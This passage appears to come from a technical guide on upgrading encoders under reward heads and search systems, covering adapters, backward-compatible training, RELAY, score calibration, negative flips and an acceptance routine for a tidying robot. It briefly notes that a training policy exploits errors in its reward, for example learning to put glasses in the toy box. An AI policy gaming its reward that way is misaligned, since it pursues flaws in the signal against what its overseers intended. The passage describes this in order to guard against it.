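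VIBRA also averages the query vectors of three different encoders during training. Averaging reward heads might likewise partly make up for scarce labels. Suppose one head scores a photograph of an upright cup 0.1 above a real upright cup and a spilled cup 0.5 below it, while another scores the spilled cup 0.1 above and the photograph 0.5 below. Their average scores both the photograph and the spilled cup 0.2 below the real cup, so it correctly ranks the real cup first, although neither head does. If both heads score the photograph above the real cup, however, no weighted average of them can correct the error. Yang and colleagues prove the corresponding result for retrieval. Reward heads trained on the same labels are likely to share errors, so averaging them is a poor substitute for labelling the photograph.

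A policy in training exploits errors in its reward, whereas people searching for pictures don't adjust their queries to exploit the encoder's mistakes. As with refitting, the labelled set therefore has to grow to include the policy's recent behaviour, and some of the new labels should be kept out of the compatibility loss for testing.

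## Translating embeddings and running two versions at once

Backward-compatible training requires access to the new encoder during its training. An engineer who gets a finished encoder from another company, or cannot afford to retrain one, can instead leave both encoders unchanged and train an adapter, which maps between the old and new feature spaces.

### Fitting a map between two encoders

The engineer encodes a sample of inputs with the old encoder φ and the new encoder φ′, then chooses the map g that minimises

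mean of ‖g(φ′(x)) − φ(x)‖²

This adapter turns new vectors into old ones, so a search service can apply it to each query and keep its gallery unchanged. Swapping φ and φ′ gives an adapter that converts the stored vectors instead, as forward-compatible training does. Converting a vector takes far less computation than encoding a picture.

*Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) standardizes each feature using its sample mean and standard deviation, then translates embeddings with rotations and affine maps. The table adds two other common choices. In the formulas, z is the vector to translate.

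| Map | Formula | Numbers to store for 768 features | Changes it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Rz, with RᵀR = I | 589,824 | Rotations, reflections and swapped axes |
| Affine | Az + b | 590,592 | The same, plus shifts, rescaling, stretching and skewing |
| Low-rank affine | UVᵀz + b, with rank 64 | 99,072 | The same as affine, but only within 64 directions |
| Small residual network | z + W₂σ(W₁z + b₁) + b₂, with 256 hidden units | 394,240 | Some curved distortions, if the two spaces already roughly line up |

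The best rotation can be computed exactly, in the same way as for the Procrustes residual. Let the columns of X be the old vectors and the columns of Y the new ones. The singular value decomposition XYᵀ = UΣVᵀ gives R = UVᵀ. If the cups' axes have swapped, XYᵀ is the matrix that exchanges the two coordinates, and so is R. R sends the upright cup from (0, 1) back to (1, 0), where the old head (2, 1) again gives it a reward of 2.

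An adapter into the old space tends to lose distinctions that only the new encoder makes, because its targets do not contain them.

Easy tests can make an adapter look better than it is. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space Cross-Model Representational Alignment Without Weight Merging* (2026) fitted linear maps between five language models, using 128 training inputs for matrices of up to 2,048 × 2,048 numbers. Among 32 candidates, a translated vector was closest to its true counterpart 70% to 97% of the time, but a search service may have millions of candidates.

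### The bar an adapter has to clear

Vejendla (2025), in *Drift-Adapter*, tested adapters on databases of a million items. The text databases held vectors from the encoder MiniLM, the new queries came from a larger encoder, MPNet, and each adapter learned from 20,000 items encoded by both. On three text collections, a rotation recovered 95% to 97% of the recall of full re-encoding, and a small residual network recovered 98% to 99%. In an upgrade of an image encoder, the rotation recovered 94% and the residual network 98%. The adapters added less than 10 microseconds to each query.

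Relative recall of this kind does not show whether the adapter is worth using. According to *When the Bill Falls*, the right comparison is with the old model, as in the practical test of backward compatibility. Write M_old, M_new and M_adapter for the recall of the old system, the fully re-encoded new system and the adapter. The adapter helps only if

M_adapter / M_new > M_old / M_new

The study used a million web passages and real search questions for which people had marked the relevant passages. It measured Recall@10, the share of these relevant passages that appear in the first ten results. Upgrading from MiniLM to the bge-base encoder raised recall from 0.8335 to 0.8805, so an adapter had to reach 94.7% of the new model's recall to match the old model. A rotation reached 46.8% of the new model's recall, and the best of five kinds of adapter reached 64%.

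The table shows this upgrade and four others. CodeSage searches program code, and the rest search text.

| Upgrade | Share of new recall needed | Rotation | Best of five kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniLM to bge-base | 94.7% | 47% | 64% |
| MiniLM to e5-base | 94.8% | 6% | 64% |
| bge-base to Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 97.1% | 86% | 86% |
| CodeSage small to base | 99.9% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B to 8B | 95.4% | 96% | 96% |

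In 14 of the 15 upgrades the study tested, every adapter did worse than leaving the old system in place. The exception was the last upgrade, between two sizes of one model family, where the gain was at most 0.0044, about a tenth of what full re-encoding would bring.

The CodeSage row shows how both findings can hold. Its adapter is within the range that Vejendla reports, but the upgrade is so small that recovering 99% of the new model's recall is still worse than using old queries on the old gallery. Vejendla does not compare the adapters with that baseline, so the 95% to 99% could be above or below it.

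The tests also differ in difficulty. Vejendla counted a result as correct if the new model would have returned it, and used documents as queries, so the adapter handled the same kind of text it had learned from. The migration study used questions as queries and human judgements to decide which results were correct. It also tried training adapters on questions, and the table shows its best figures across three kinds of training data. The type of query therefore can't be the whole explanation.

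Vejendla's encoders also seem to have been unusually similar. Even without an adapter, new queries retrieved 59% to 72% of the correct results in the text databases, whereas unrelated encoders usually score close to zero. When the old encoder was a much simpler one that averaged word vectors, the best adapter recovered only 71.5%.

### Adapters that beat the old model

A perfect least-squares fit would only reproduce the old model's results, as would any encoder that imitates the old query vectors. To outperform the old model, the adapter has to keep information that only the new encoder provides.

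Byun therefore adds three terms to the least-squares loss. One trains a second network to reconstruct the new vector from the translated one. The other two preserve the new space's distances between pairs of vectors and angles within groups of three. In the earlier example, the old encoder mistook a blurry picture of Ann for Bob. Preserving the new distances pulls that picture's translated vector towards those of Ann's other pictures, which lie near her old vectors.

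Byun tested an upgrade from CLIP, an older image-text encoder, to GME, which is built on a large multimodal language model. The old system put the right picture first for 52.5% of captions. Plain least squares scored 50.2%, and adding the extra terms raised this to 61.9%. On a broader set of 36 tasks, with another new encoder, the old system scored 40.3%, least squares 20.0% and the full method 49.6%.

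The upgrade to GME was also large. The new model reached 75.6% recall on captions after full re-encoding, so an adapter needed only 69% of that recall to match the old model. Byun's results are therefore compatible with the migration study, where adapters needed more than 90% of the new model's recall to match the old model in most text upgrades and had no terms for preserving the new geometry.

### An adapter in front of an old reward head

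An adapter from the new space to the old one can also feed a reward head that nobody wants to change. If both the adapter and the head are linear, then

w · (Aφ′(x) + b) = (Aᵀw) · φ′(x) + w · b

which is simply a new linear head with a bias. Fitting the adapter is therefore another way to refit the head, using the old features as targets instead of reward labels. It needs no labels, and one adapter serves every head that reads the old features. An adapter in the other direction can translate a stored goal whose original picture is gone.

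But the adapter carries over the old head's mistakes, as any refit to old scores does. It is also fitted to all the features rather than to the reward. If its estimate of an input's old features is off by e, the reward changes by w · e, which can be large even when the average squared error is small. Vejendla's adapters failed most often on rare names and on items at the border between topics. An adapter for rewards could likewise fail on rare but important outcomes.

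*Cross-Version Compatibility of TESSERA Embeddings Through Lightweight Translation* (2026) trains a classifier on genuine vectors from the target version, then runs it unchanged on translated vectors. This is a suitable test for such an adapter because any loss of accuracy shows how the translation affects the component that uses the vectors. The study also compares direct translation with translation through an intermediate version, which is a useful check before chaining adapters over several upgrades.

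Experiments with reinforcement learning agents show that a fixed component can work on translated features. *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching* fitted a map from one agent's encoder to another agent's controller, using paired observations made by replaying the same actions in both environments or by recolouring the images. In the racing game, agents joined this way scored 822 when the encoder and controller had both trained on green grass, compared with 781 for the relative representations method. On the task with a speed limit, they scored 764, compared with 268 for relative representations.

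In LunarLander, the translated agents did much worse than agents that kept their own encoder. The study suggests that a slight mismatch in the features can send the spacecraft off course and make it crash. Whether a translation error matters therefore depends on how the system uses the features, so the average error across tasks is a poor guide to how well a translation will work in any one of them.

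### Reuse delays the re-encoding

If the service plans to retire its old gallery, an adapter, like the shortlist method described earlier, only postpones the re-encoding. Vejendla and *When the Bill Falls* agree on this.

The migration study recommends shortlists instead of adapters. An engineer can predict the cost without running the new encoder, by counting how many different documents appear on the old gallery's shortlists. If m queries each drew K of the N documents independently, the share to encode would be

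1 − (1 − K/N)^m

For 6,980 queries, 50 documents per shortlist and a million documents, this gives 29.5%. The true share was 25% to 27%, because popular documents appear on many shortlists. With the same queries and the full collection of 8.8 million passages, the share fell below 4%. Encoding 50 documents on one graphics card delays each query by 31 to 187 milliseconds.

If the migration must finish, reusing stored vectors never avoids re-encoding. A service can avoid it by converting those vectors and keeping the results permanently, with some loss of quality. In one image-search upgrade described below, a fully converted gallery reached 72.1%, compared with 75.6% for re-encoding. In another, the figures were 61.0% and 73.2%.

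### RELAY: one encoder at a time

In *RELAY*, Wang and colleagues train the two sides of an image-search system in turn. The query encoder turns a caption into a vector q, and the document encoder turns each picture into a vector d. Their score is the cosine of the angle between them. Training proceeds in three stages:

1. Train the new query encoder to find the right pictures in the old gallery, whose vectors stay fixed.
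2. Freeze that query encoder and train a new document encoder to work with it. The service then re-encodes its pictures one by one, and the same query vector searches old and new entries throughout.
3. Once every picture has a new vector, optionally train the query encoder again, with the gallery fixed.

Each stage uses the ordinary retrieval loss,

−log [exp(q · d⁺/τ) / Σⱼ exp(q · dⱼ/τ)]

where all vectors have length 1, d⁺ is the right picture, the sum runs over all the pictures in the training batch, and τ is a constant. The gradient updates only the side in training. In the first stage, the query encoder also learns a matrix that projects its output into the old space. The third stage removes this matrix.

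The table shows Recall@1, the share of captions for which the correct picture ranked first, averaged over two photograph collections. Qwen here refers to a family of image–text encoders, with sizes given in billions of weights.

| Upgrade | Old system | New queries, old gallery | All pictures re-encoded | After stage 3 | Both encoders trained together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2B, retrained | 61.1% | 71.3% | 73.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% |
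| CLIP to Qwen 2B | 50.1% | 59.7% | 69.2% | 72.2% | 73.2% |
| Qwen 2B to 8B | 61.1% | 69.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% | 75.6% |

The service therefore gains 9 to 10 points before it re-encodes any pictures, and it ends within a point of a system trained without regard to the old gallery. Some of the early gain probably comes from training on captions like those in the test, since the old systems had no such training.

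Training the document encoder against the frozen queries also worked better than translation. To test translation, Wang and colleagues encoded pictures with the jointly trained system, mapped the embeddings linearly into the old space and searched them with the same frozen queries. With the whole gallery replaced, RELAY's embeddings scored 0.9, 5.1 and 3.1 points higher than the translated ones in the three upgrades.

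For a linear reward head, w corresponds to the query vector and φ(x) to the picture's vector. The stages are then refitting the head on the old features, training a new encoder for that head, and refitting the head again. The same head would work with both encoders during the change, provided there are labels for each stage.

### Thirteen methods compared

Wang and colleagues compared RELAY with 12 other methods, including MCT, which comes from *Metric Compatible Training for Online Backfilling in Large-Scale Retrieval* (Seo, Uzunbas and colleagues, 2023). MCT builds on rank merging, a simpler method that searches the old and new parts of the gallery separately, each with its own query encoder, and merges the results by distance. MCT replaces the old query encoder with a small network that translates new queries. It trains the system to score a correct match in either part of the gallery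 above wrong matches in both parts.

The table covers the upgrade from CLIP to Qwen 2B. "Average" is the mean recall as the replaced share of the gallery grows from 0% to 100%. The last four methods convert the whole gallery first, and their figures begin after that conversion.

| Method | Approach | Start | Average, raw scores | Average, calibrated scores | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | Ignores the old gallery | 0.1% | 38.7% | 37.6% | 73.2% |
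| XBT | Projection learned from text, then fine-tuning | 48.5% | 39.7% | 58.0% | 69.7% |
| MKP-Adapter | Byun's adapter | 53.0% | 40.9% | 59.3% | 68.3% |
| SLERP | Blend of the old query and the rotated new one | 55.8% | 41.9% | 61.3% | 71.2% |
| BT² | Compatible encoder with 32 extra features | 61.3% | 42.3% | 65.3% | 72.3% |
| RACT | Compatible encoder trained against old and new wrong matches | 50.9% | 46.1% | 58.8% | 69.9% |
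| Rank merging | Two separate searches | 50.1% | 45.1% | 58.7% | 73.2% |
| MCT | Two searches with comparable distances | 50.5% | 59.4% | 60.2% | 71.7% |
| RELAY | One encoder at a time | 59.7% | 49.2% | 62.3% | 72.2% |
| FastFill | Conversion of stored vectors | 55.5% | 43.7% | 62.5% | 73.2% |
| λ-Orth | Nearly rigid maps to the old space, plus conversion | 59.1% | 62.9% | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| BiCT | Compatible encoder plus conversion | 53.6% | 61.6% | 61.8% | 71.8% |
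| Embedding-Converter | Conversion that preserves distances | 61.0% | 67.0% | 66.6% | 73.2% |

No method is best throughout. Joint training ends highest but cannot search the old gallery. Among the methods that need no conversion, BT² starts highest and has the best average after calibration, while MCT has the best average with raw scores. In both Qwen-to-Qwen upgrades, RELAY starts highest and has the best averages in this group. Embedding-Converter does well once the gallery is converted, but its queries are useless against the original CLIP vectors. The main comparison used one training run per method, and several methods had to be adapted from classification to captions.

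The comparison also shows when a simple adapter is enough. In the upgrade from Qwen 2B to 8B, new queries had only 0.03% recall on the old gallery, but a plain rotation raised this to 66.8%, above the old system's 61.1%. The two encoders belong to one family, as did those in the migration study's only success. The upgrade also improved recall much more than in that study, so the rotation needed to recover only 81% of the new system's recall to match the old system, and it recovered 88%.

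### When old and new vectors compete

The raw averages are low because many methods fail while the gallery is mixed. BT² ranked the right picture first for 61.27% of captions on the untouched gallery, but for 13.81% after the service had replaced a tenth of the pictures.

| Share of gallery replaced | 0% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BT², raw scores | 61.3% | 13.8% | 22.1% | 39.5% | 56.6% | 66.1% | 72.3% |
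| MCT, raw scores | 50.5% | 51.3% | 53.6% | 58.6% | 64.7% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| RELAY, raw scores | 59.7% | 38.6% | 36.6% | 44.8% | 57.0% | 64.3% | 69.2% |
| RELAY, calibrated | 59.7% | 59.0% | 59.7% | 61.4% | 64.2% | 66.6% | 69.2% |

Suppose a caption scores 0.30 with the right picture and 0.25 with a wrong one when both have old vectors, while new vectors give 0.70 for the right picture and 0.50 for a wrong one. Each version ranks its own pictures correctly, but in a mixed gallery a wrong picture with a new vector (0.50) outranks the right picture with an old one (0.30). If new vectors always outscored old ones, searches could succeed only for captions whose right picture had already been re-encoded, which is about 10% of captions when a tenth of the gallery has been re-encoded. BT² came close to this limit.

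Wang and colleagues corrected the scores without changing any vector. For each encoder version v, they fitted a function g_v that never decreases, by minimising

Σ weight · (g_v(score) − y)²

where y is 1 for a right picture and 0 for a wrong one. This is called isotonic regression. The data came from separate development captions, each with its right picture, 50 high-scoring wrong pictures and 50 random ones. In the example, the functions might send both 0.30 on the old scale and 0.70 on the new one to 0.8, and both wrong scores to 0.1, so the right old picture wins.

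Where BT² had fallen to 13.81%, calibration restored it to 61.42%. The calibration functions keep the order within each version, so they change only comparisons between versions, and results on a fully old or fully new gallery stay the same. Calibration raised the average during re-encoding in 33 of 39 cases across the 13 methods and three upgrades.

Using one query encoder for both versions did not solve the problem, since RELAY also dropped to 36.6% with raw scores. Rank merging fell from 50.1% to 24.1%, although Seo and colleagues had found that it improved steadily on two image-classification datasets. They warned that two models' distances can differ in scale, which is strongly the case for CLIP and Qwen. MCT avoided the drop because its training already compares right matches with wrong ones from both versions.

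### Rewards from two encoder versions

The same failure can occur when an agent compares rewards from different encoder versions. Suppose the old encoder and head score the upright cup 2 and the spilled cup 1, while a new pair, trained only on preferences, scores them 7 and 6. Both pairs rank the upright cup higher. But if the agent compares the old score for the upright cup with the new score for the spilled one, it will prefer the spilled cup, 6 to 2.

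Such comparisons arise easily. For example, a replay buffer may hold rewards from before and after an update. Or a system may sample several answers from a language model and keep the highest-scoring one while half the servers still run the old reward model, so the choice depends partly on which server scored which answer. Testing each version separately on the reference set would not reveal the problem.

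The simplest remedy is to use a single version to score all competing items, which means recomputing old rewards from the raw inputs. If those inputs are gone, an engineer can score a shared reference set with both versions and fit a function from one scale to the other. For the cups, subtracting 5 from the new rewards is enough.

A function that preserves order cannot repair a version that ranks outcomes wrongly, so each version still has to pass the old-head test. Isotonic regression also distorts the gaps between scores and can make unequal scores equal. This does not change which of several answers ranks best if a tie-breaking rule keeps the original order, as in RELAY. An agent that chooses between gambles also needs accurate gaps, so its scores should be calibrated to labelled reward values and checked on separate inputs.

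## Choosing a method and testing an encoder before it is used

The choice between these methods depends mostly on what the engineer has kept and what the objective has to do. Five questions settle most of it:

- Are the raw inputs still available, or only their vectors?
- Are there labels, and can people supply more?
- Does the objective need distinctions that the old features lack?
- How often will the encoder change?
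- Does the system only rank outcomes, or does it also use an absolute threshold?

The table shows how each method copes with the difficult answer to each question.

| Method | Raw inputs are gone | Labels are scarce | New distinctions matter | Encoder changes often | A threshold matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy for the objective | Good: stored goals still match it | Good: the head needs no refit | Poor: the copy cannot learn them | Good: the copy stays the same | Good: saved inputs keep their scores |
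| Joint training | Poor: old labels have no inputs to train on | Poor: the head falls behind | Good, if labels cover them | Good: the head learns at every step | Fair: numeric labels hold the scale, rankings do not |
| Refitting and re-encoding | Impossible: there is nothing to encode | Poor for heads, good for goal images | Good: new labels can teach the head | Fair: every release needs a refit and tests | Fair: the threshold needs a reset |
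| Slow copy | Poor: only recent vectors stay usable | Poor: a fixed head still goes stale | Good, if the head keeps learning | Good: the head has time to adjust | Poor: scores creep past the threshold |
| Penalty on change | Fair: fresh inputs work while the old encoder still runs | Good: old features or rewards are the targets | Fair: only unpenalised directions are free | Fair: the reference must be the original version | Good, if it limits changes in reward |
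| Backward-compatible training | Good: old vectors stay comparable | Poor: without labels it copies old mistakes | Fair: the old head restricts the features | Poor: compatibility fades along a chain | Fair: the threshold needs a new check |
| Adapter | Good: it can convert stored vectors | Good: paired features replace labels | Poor: a map to the old space tends to drop them | Fair: every version needs its own map | Fair: translation errors shift scores |

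Saving the raw inputs makes sense even if the current method doesn't use them, because deleted inputs can't be re-encoded. Losing them is the one problem here that an engineer can't fix later, unlike too few labels or a badly set threshold.

If the objective needs no new distinctions, a frozen copy of the encoder is usually the simplest choice. Refitting is usually simplest if the objective does need them and labels exist. An engineer can also combine the two by computing a robot's reward from a frozen copy while the robot's own encoder trains every day, and replacing the copy and refitting the head twice a year. The engineer then has to test two reward upgrades a year instead of hundreds.

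### An upgrade that improves the average

Suppose a tidying robot's reward head scores pictures of a room. An engineer tests a new encoder on 1,000 pairs of outcomes that were not used for fitting. A person has marked the better outcome in each pair. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Version | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Old encoder, old head | 920 |
| New encoder, old head | 710 |
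| New encoder, refitted head | 950 |

The old-head test fails and the refit-head test passes, so the coordinates have probably moved. With a refitted head, the new encoder seems to be three percentage points better than the old one.

In a pair-by-pair comparison, the upgrade corrected 70 pairs that the old version got wrong, but it got 40 wrong that the old version got right. Of those 40 pairs, 30 involve glass objects.

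| Pairs | Number | Old version right | Lost | Gained | New version right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With glass objects | 100 | 90 | 30 | 2 | 62 |
| Without glass | 900 | 830 | 10 | 68 | 888 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 40 | 70 | 950 |

Accuracy on pairs containing glass fell from 90% to 62%, while accuracy on all other pairs rose from 92% to 99%. Average accuracy still rose because only a tenth of the pairs contain glass. The average also counts every mistake equally. If a mistake with glass does ten times as much harm as any other, the losses add up to 310 and the gains to only 88.

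The direction of the errors matters too. Suppose that in 26 of the 30 lost pairs, the new version gives a higher reward to a drinking glass in the toy box than to one on the shelf. Training will then teach the robot to put glasses in the toy box at every opportunity, so an error in 3% of the test pairs could become something the robot does every day.

A significance test on the total would not catch this. Irankhah and Arif (2026), in *RAGFlip*, give a 95% interval for the net gain when both versions face the same cases. For the robot it is

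70 − 40 ± 1.96 √(1,000 · (0.07 + 0.04 − 0.03²)) ≈ 30 ± 20

so the overall improvement is unlikely to be chance, and the robot is still worse with glass.

Real updates show the same pattern. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked successive versions of two language models 2,000 exam questions, ten times each. Llama 3.1 scored 1.6 percentage points higher overall than Llama 3 but got worse at physics. Qwen 3 scored 2.8 points higher overall than Qwen 2.5 but got worse at law. Asking the Llama models each question only once missed 42% of the questions on which performance had reliably changed. A language model that samples its verdicts therefore needs several runs per case, whereas a reward head needs only one because it always gives the same picture the same score.

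The old version should stay in use while the engineer looks for the cause of the glass errors:

1. Inspect the 30 lost pairs and check their labels.
2. Fit a fresh head to the old encoder's features, using the same labels as the refit. If this head also does badly on glass, the fitting data probably contain too few glass examples.
3. Collect more glass labels, refit the head on the new features and test it on held-out glass pairs. If it does well, the extra labels solve the problem. If it doesn't, the new encoder has probably lost the relevant information, and the reward should keep using a frozen copy of the old one.
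4. Test the repaired version on glass pairs that played no part in the diagnosis, and again on the 900 pairs without glass, because the extra labels may have made the head worse elsewhere.

### Measuring and reducing negative flips

The 40 lost pairs are what *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls negative flips, cases that an old version gets right and a new one gets wrong. The paper's negative flip rate is the share of all test cases that flip this way, which is 4% for the robot. Irankhah and Arif divide by the old version's successes instead, which gives 40/920, or 4.3%. The two rates differ more when the old version was weak. In one of Irankhah and Arif's tests, replacing a keyword search with the neural encoder E5 raised the number of questions with a relevant result from 1,600 to 2,959 out of 3,452, but 63 questions that had a relevant result before no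 longer did. Those 63 are 1.8% of all questions and 3.9% of the old successes.

Yan and colleagues also compare the flip rate with what it would be if the two versions made unrelated mistakes:

flip rate / (old accuracy × new error rate)

The robot's result is 0.04 / (0.92 × 0.05) = 0.87, close to the 1 expected if the two versions' mistakes were unrelated. Of the new version's 50 mistakes, 40 are new, and the old version also made the other 10. Yan and colleagues got 0.30 when they trained the same image network twice on the same data.

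Even between those two networks, which both had error rates of about 30%, 6.4% of the test images were negative flips. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) reports flip rates of at least 1.55% in language tasks after changes as small as a new random seed. So some of the robot's 40 flips may come from refitting the head rather than from the encoder. Refitting the head on several random samples of the labels would help separate the two causes, because flips caused by the encoder should appear in nearly every refit.

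To reduce flips, Yan and colleagues trained the new network to imitate the old one, mainly where the old one was right. Their method, focal distillation, adds this term to the loss:

mean of (α + β · c(x)) · D(x)

D(x) is half the squared distance between the two networks' outputs for image x before conversion to probabilities, and c(x) is 1 if the old network classified x correctly and 0 otherwise. With α = 1 and β = 5, images the old network got right count six times as much as the others.

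| How the new network trains | Error rate | Negative flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 30.3% | 6.4% |
| Backward-compatible training | 29.7% | 6.4% |
| Imitating the old network equally on all images | 31.1% | 3.9% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% |
| Averaging 16 networks, in both the old and the new version | 26.0% | 1.7% |

Backward-compatible training made almost no difference to the number of flips, which are cases the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. An encoder that works with old embeddings can therefore still lose many of the old version's correct answers. Averaging worked best but takes 16 times the computation. Focal distillation needs only one network, though flips rose to 6.9% with β = 20. A similar weighting could improve the penalty on reward changes by protecting the old rewards most where they agree with human rankings and leaving the old head's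 mistakes freer to change.

Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, replaced a base language model and retrained the small set of added weights that adapts it to a task, which is similar to refitting a head on a new encoder. Moving from Llama 1 to Llama 2 left accuracy on a multiple-choice test at about 73%, but 10.3% of the answers flipped from right to wrong. They then trained the added weights further to imitate the old model wherever the model in training predicted the wrong word, and the new model everywhere else. This cut the flips to 6.1% and raised accuracy to 80%. The benefit was usually smaller when the new model was already much better than the old one. On the same test, the extra training only cut flips from 2.5% to 2.3% in the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, and it raised them from 3.1% to 3.3% in the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2. On mathematics problems, however,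 it cut flips in the update to Phi 2 from 5.9% to 4.2%.

Adding new classes makes flips more common. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* that the new classes crowd the old ones, so a small shift is enough to change an answer. During training they add a fixed bonus to the scores of the new classes, which forces the network to separate the old classes more clearly, and they remove the bonus afterwards. They also train the network to match the correct answers of both the old model and an unconstrained new one. On ImageNet, the method lowered flips from 9.2% to 6.1% with almost no change in overall error.

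Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, found no easily computed signal that could reduce labelling by identifying flips across tasks and models. On school mathematics problems, how far a model's features had moved barely predicted which correct answers would be lost, with an AUROC of at most 0.59. On harder problems, it helped with some updates. Flips also aren't limited to close decisions, since *ELODI* (2022) reports that the ones that averaging removes are typically not near the boundary between two answers.

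### When the new features separate what the old ones merged

Suppose the old encoder gave full and empty cups the same features, and the new one separates them. Clearing away a full cup may mean taking somebody's coffee, but the old objective doesn't determine whether it should earn less reward than clearing away an empty one. The same problem arose with the cups of water and bleach. This is a small version of de Blanc's ontological crisis. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023) uses the term "value extrapolation" for extending a reward to situations beyond those that originally defined it.

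Counting flips does not reveal the problem if the reference set has no pair that compares clearing a full cup with clearing an empty one, because the count stays the same however the new head scores full cups. A stored goal picture can also introduce an unintended preference. If the cup in the picture happened to be empty, re-encoding the picture makes empty cups closer to the goal than full ones.

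The encoder can influence how a reward treats cases the labels leave open. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained reward models on the same preferences with the same settings, starting from either Llama or Gemma. They then scored one-word answers to questions such as what the greatest thing ever is. The Llama version ranked words about achievement and ability higher, while the Gemma version ranked words about love and relationships higher. Reducing this difference took roughly 100,000 labelled pairs or more, and a third base model, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000. Refitting a head on the original labels therefore may not restore the original objective, even if the head does well on held-out pairs.

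An engineer can search for new distinctions by listing pairs of inputs that were close together in the old features and are far apart in the new ones. Many pairs will be irrelevant, such as a red mug and a blue one. The first pairs to label are those whose two inputs get clearly different rewards from the refitted head. Until they are labeled, the engineer can keep giving both outcomes the same reward, but the robot will then keep clearing away full cups. It is safer to have the robot leave full cups alone and ask.

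### An acceptance routine

1. Fix the reference set and the limits before looking at any results. The set should cover rare but costly outcomes and include recent ones from systems built on both encoders. For language models this matters because, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) found, reward models tend to rank their own base model's outputs higher than other reward models do. The limits can follow a form that *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes from earlier work, in which a new model has to improve while its flip rate stays at zero or below a set maximum.

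2. Count flips in each category, and set stricter limits where mistakes cost more. Small categories prove little. If none of 100 glass pairs flips, the true rate could still be about 3%, because the 95% upper limit after n cases without a flip is roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 pairs. If a category looks bad only after a search through dozens of them, it needs fresh pairs to rule out chance.

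3. Check the thresholds by counting how many saved inputs cross them under each version. If the system plans under risk, compare the margins between rewards too.

4. Start the trial run by scoring live outcomes with both versions while the old reward still controls the robot, and have people label the cases where the two disagree. Then train a policy on the new reward in simulation or on a single robot, and inspect the outcomes that score highest. A policy can find errors that no saved input contains.

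5. Keep a way back. The old encoder, normaliser, head, goals and thresholds should stay available as one set, and the engineer should decide in advance what would trigger a return to them. The old policy has to stay available too. If the new reward has taught the robot to put glasses in the toy box, restoring the old reward won't change that habit until the robot has trained again.

An update can sometimes be reversed for only some cases. Sheng and Lu sent the 10% of cases with the highest estimated risk back to the old model. This also discarded correct answers from the new model, so only one of the three updates they highlight had a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. They had chosen the risk signal after seeing the results.

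The tidying robot can use a simpler rule because its flips are concentrated in one category, glass. If it scores every pair that contains glass with the old version and all other pairs with the new one, it ranks 90 + 888 = 978 pairs correctly, more than either version alone. This requires running both encoders and recognising glass reliably. Mixing the versions can also produce circular preferences when there are more than two options. For example, the new version might rank A above B, while the old version ranks B above a glass outcome C, and C above A. The robot can avoid this by scoring all the options in a decision with the old version if any of them contains glass.
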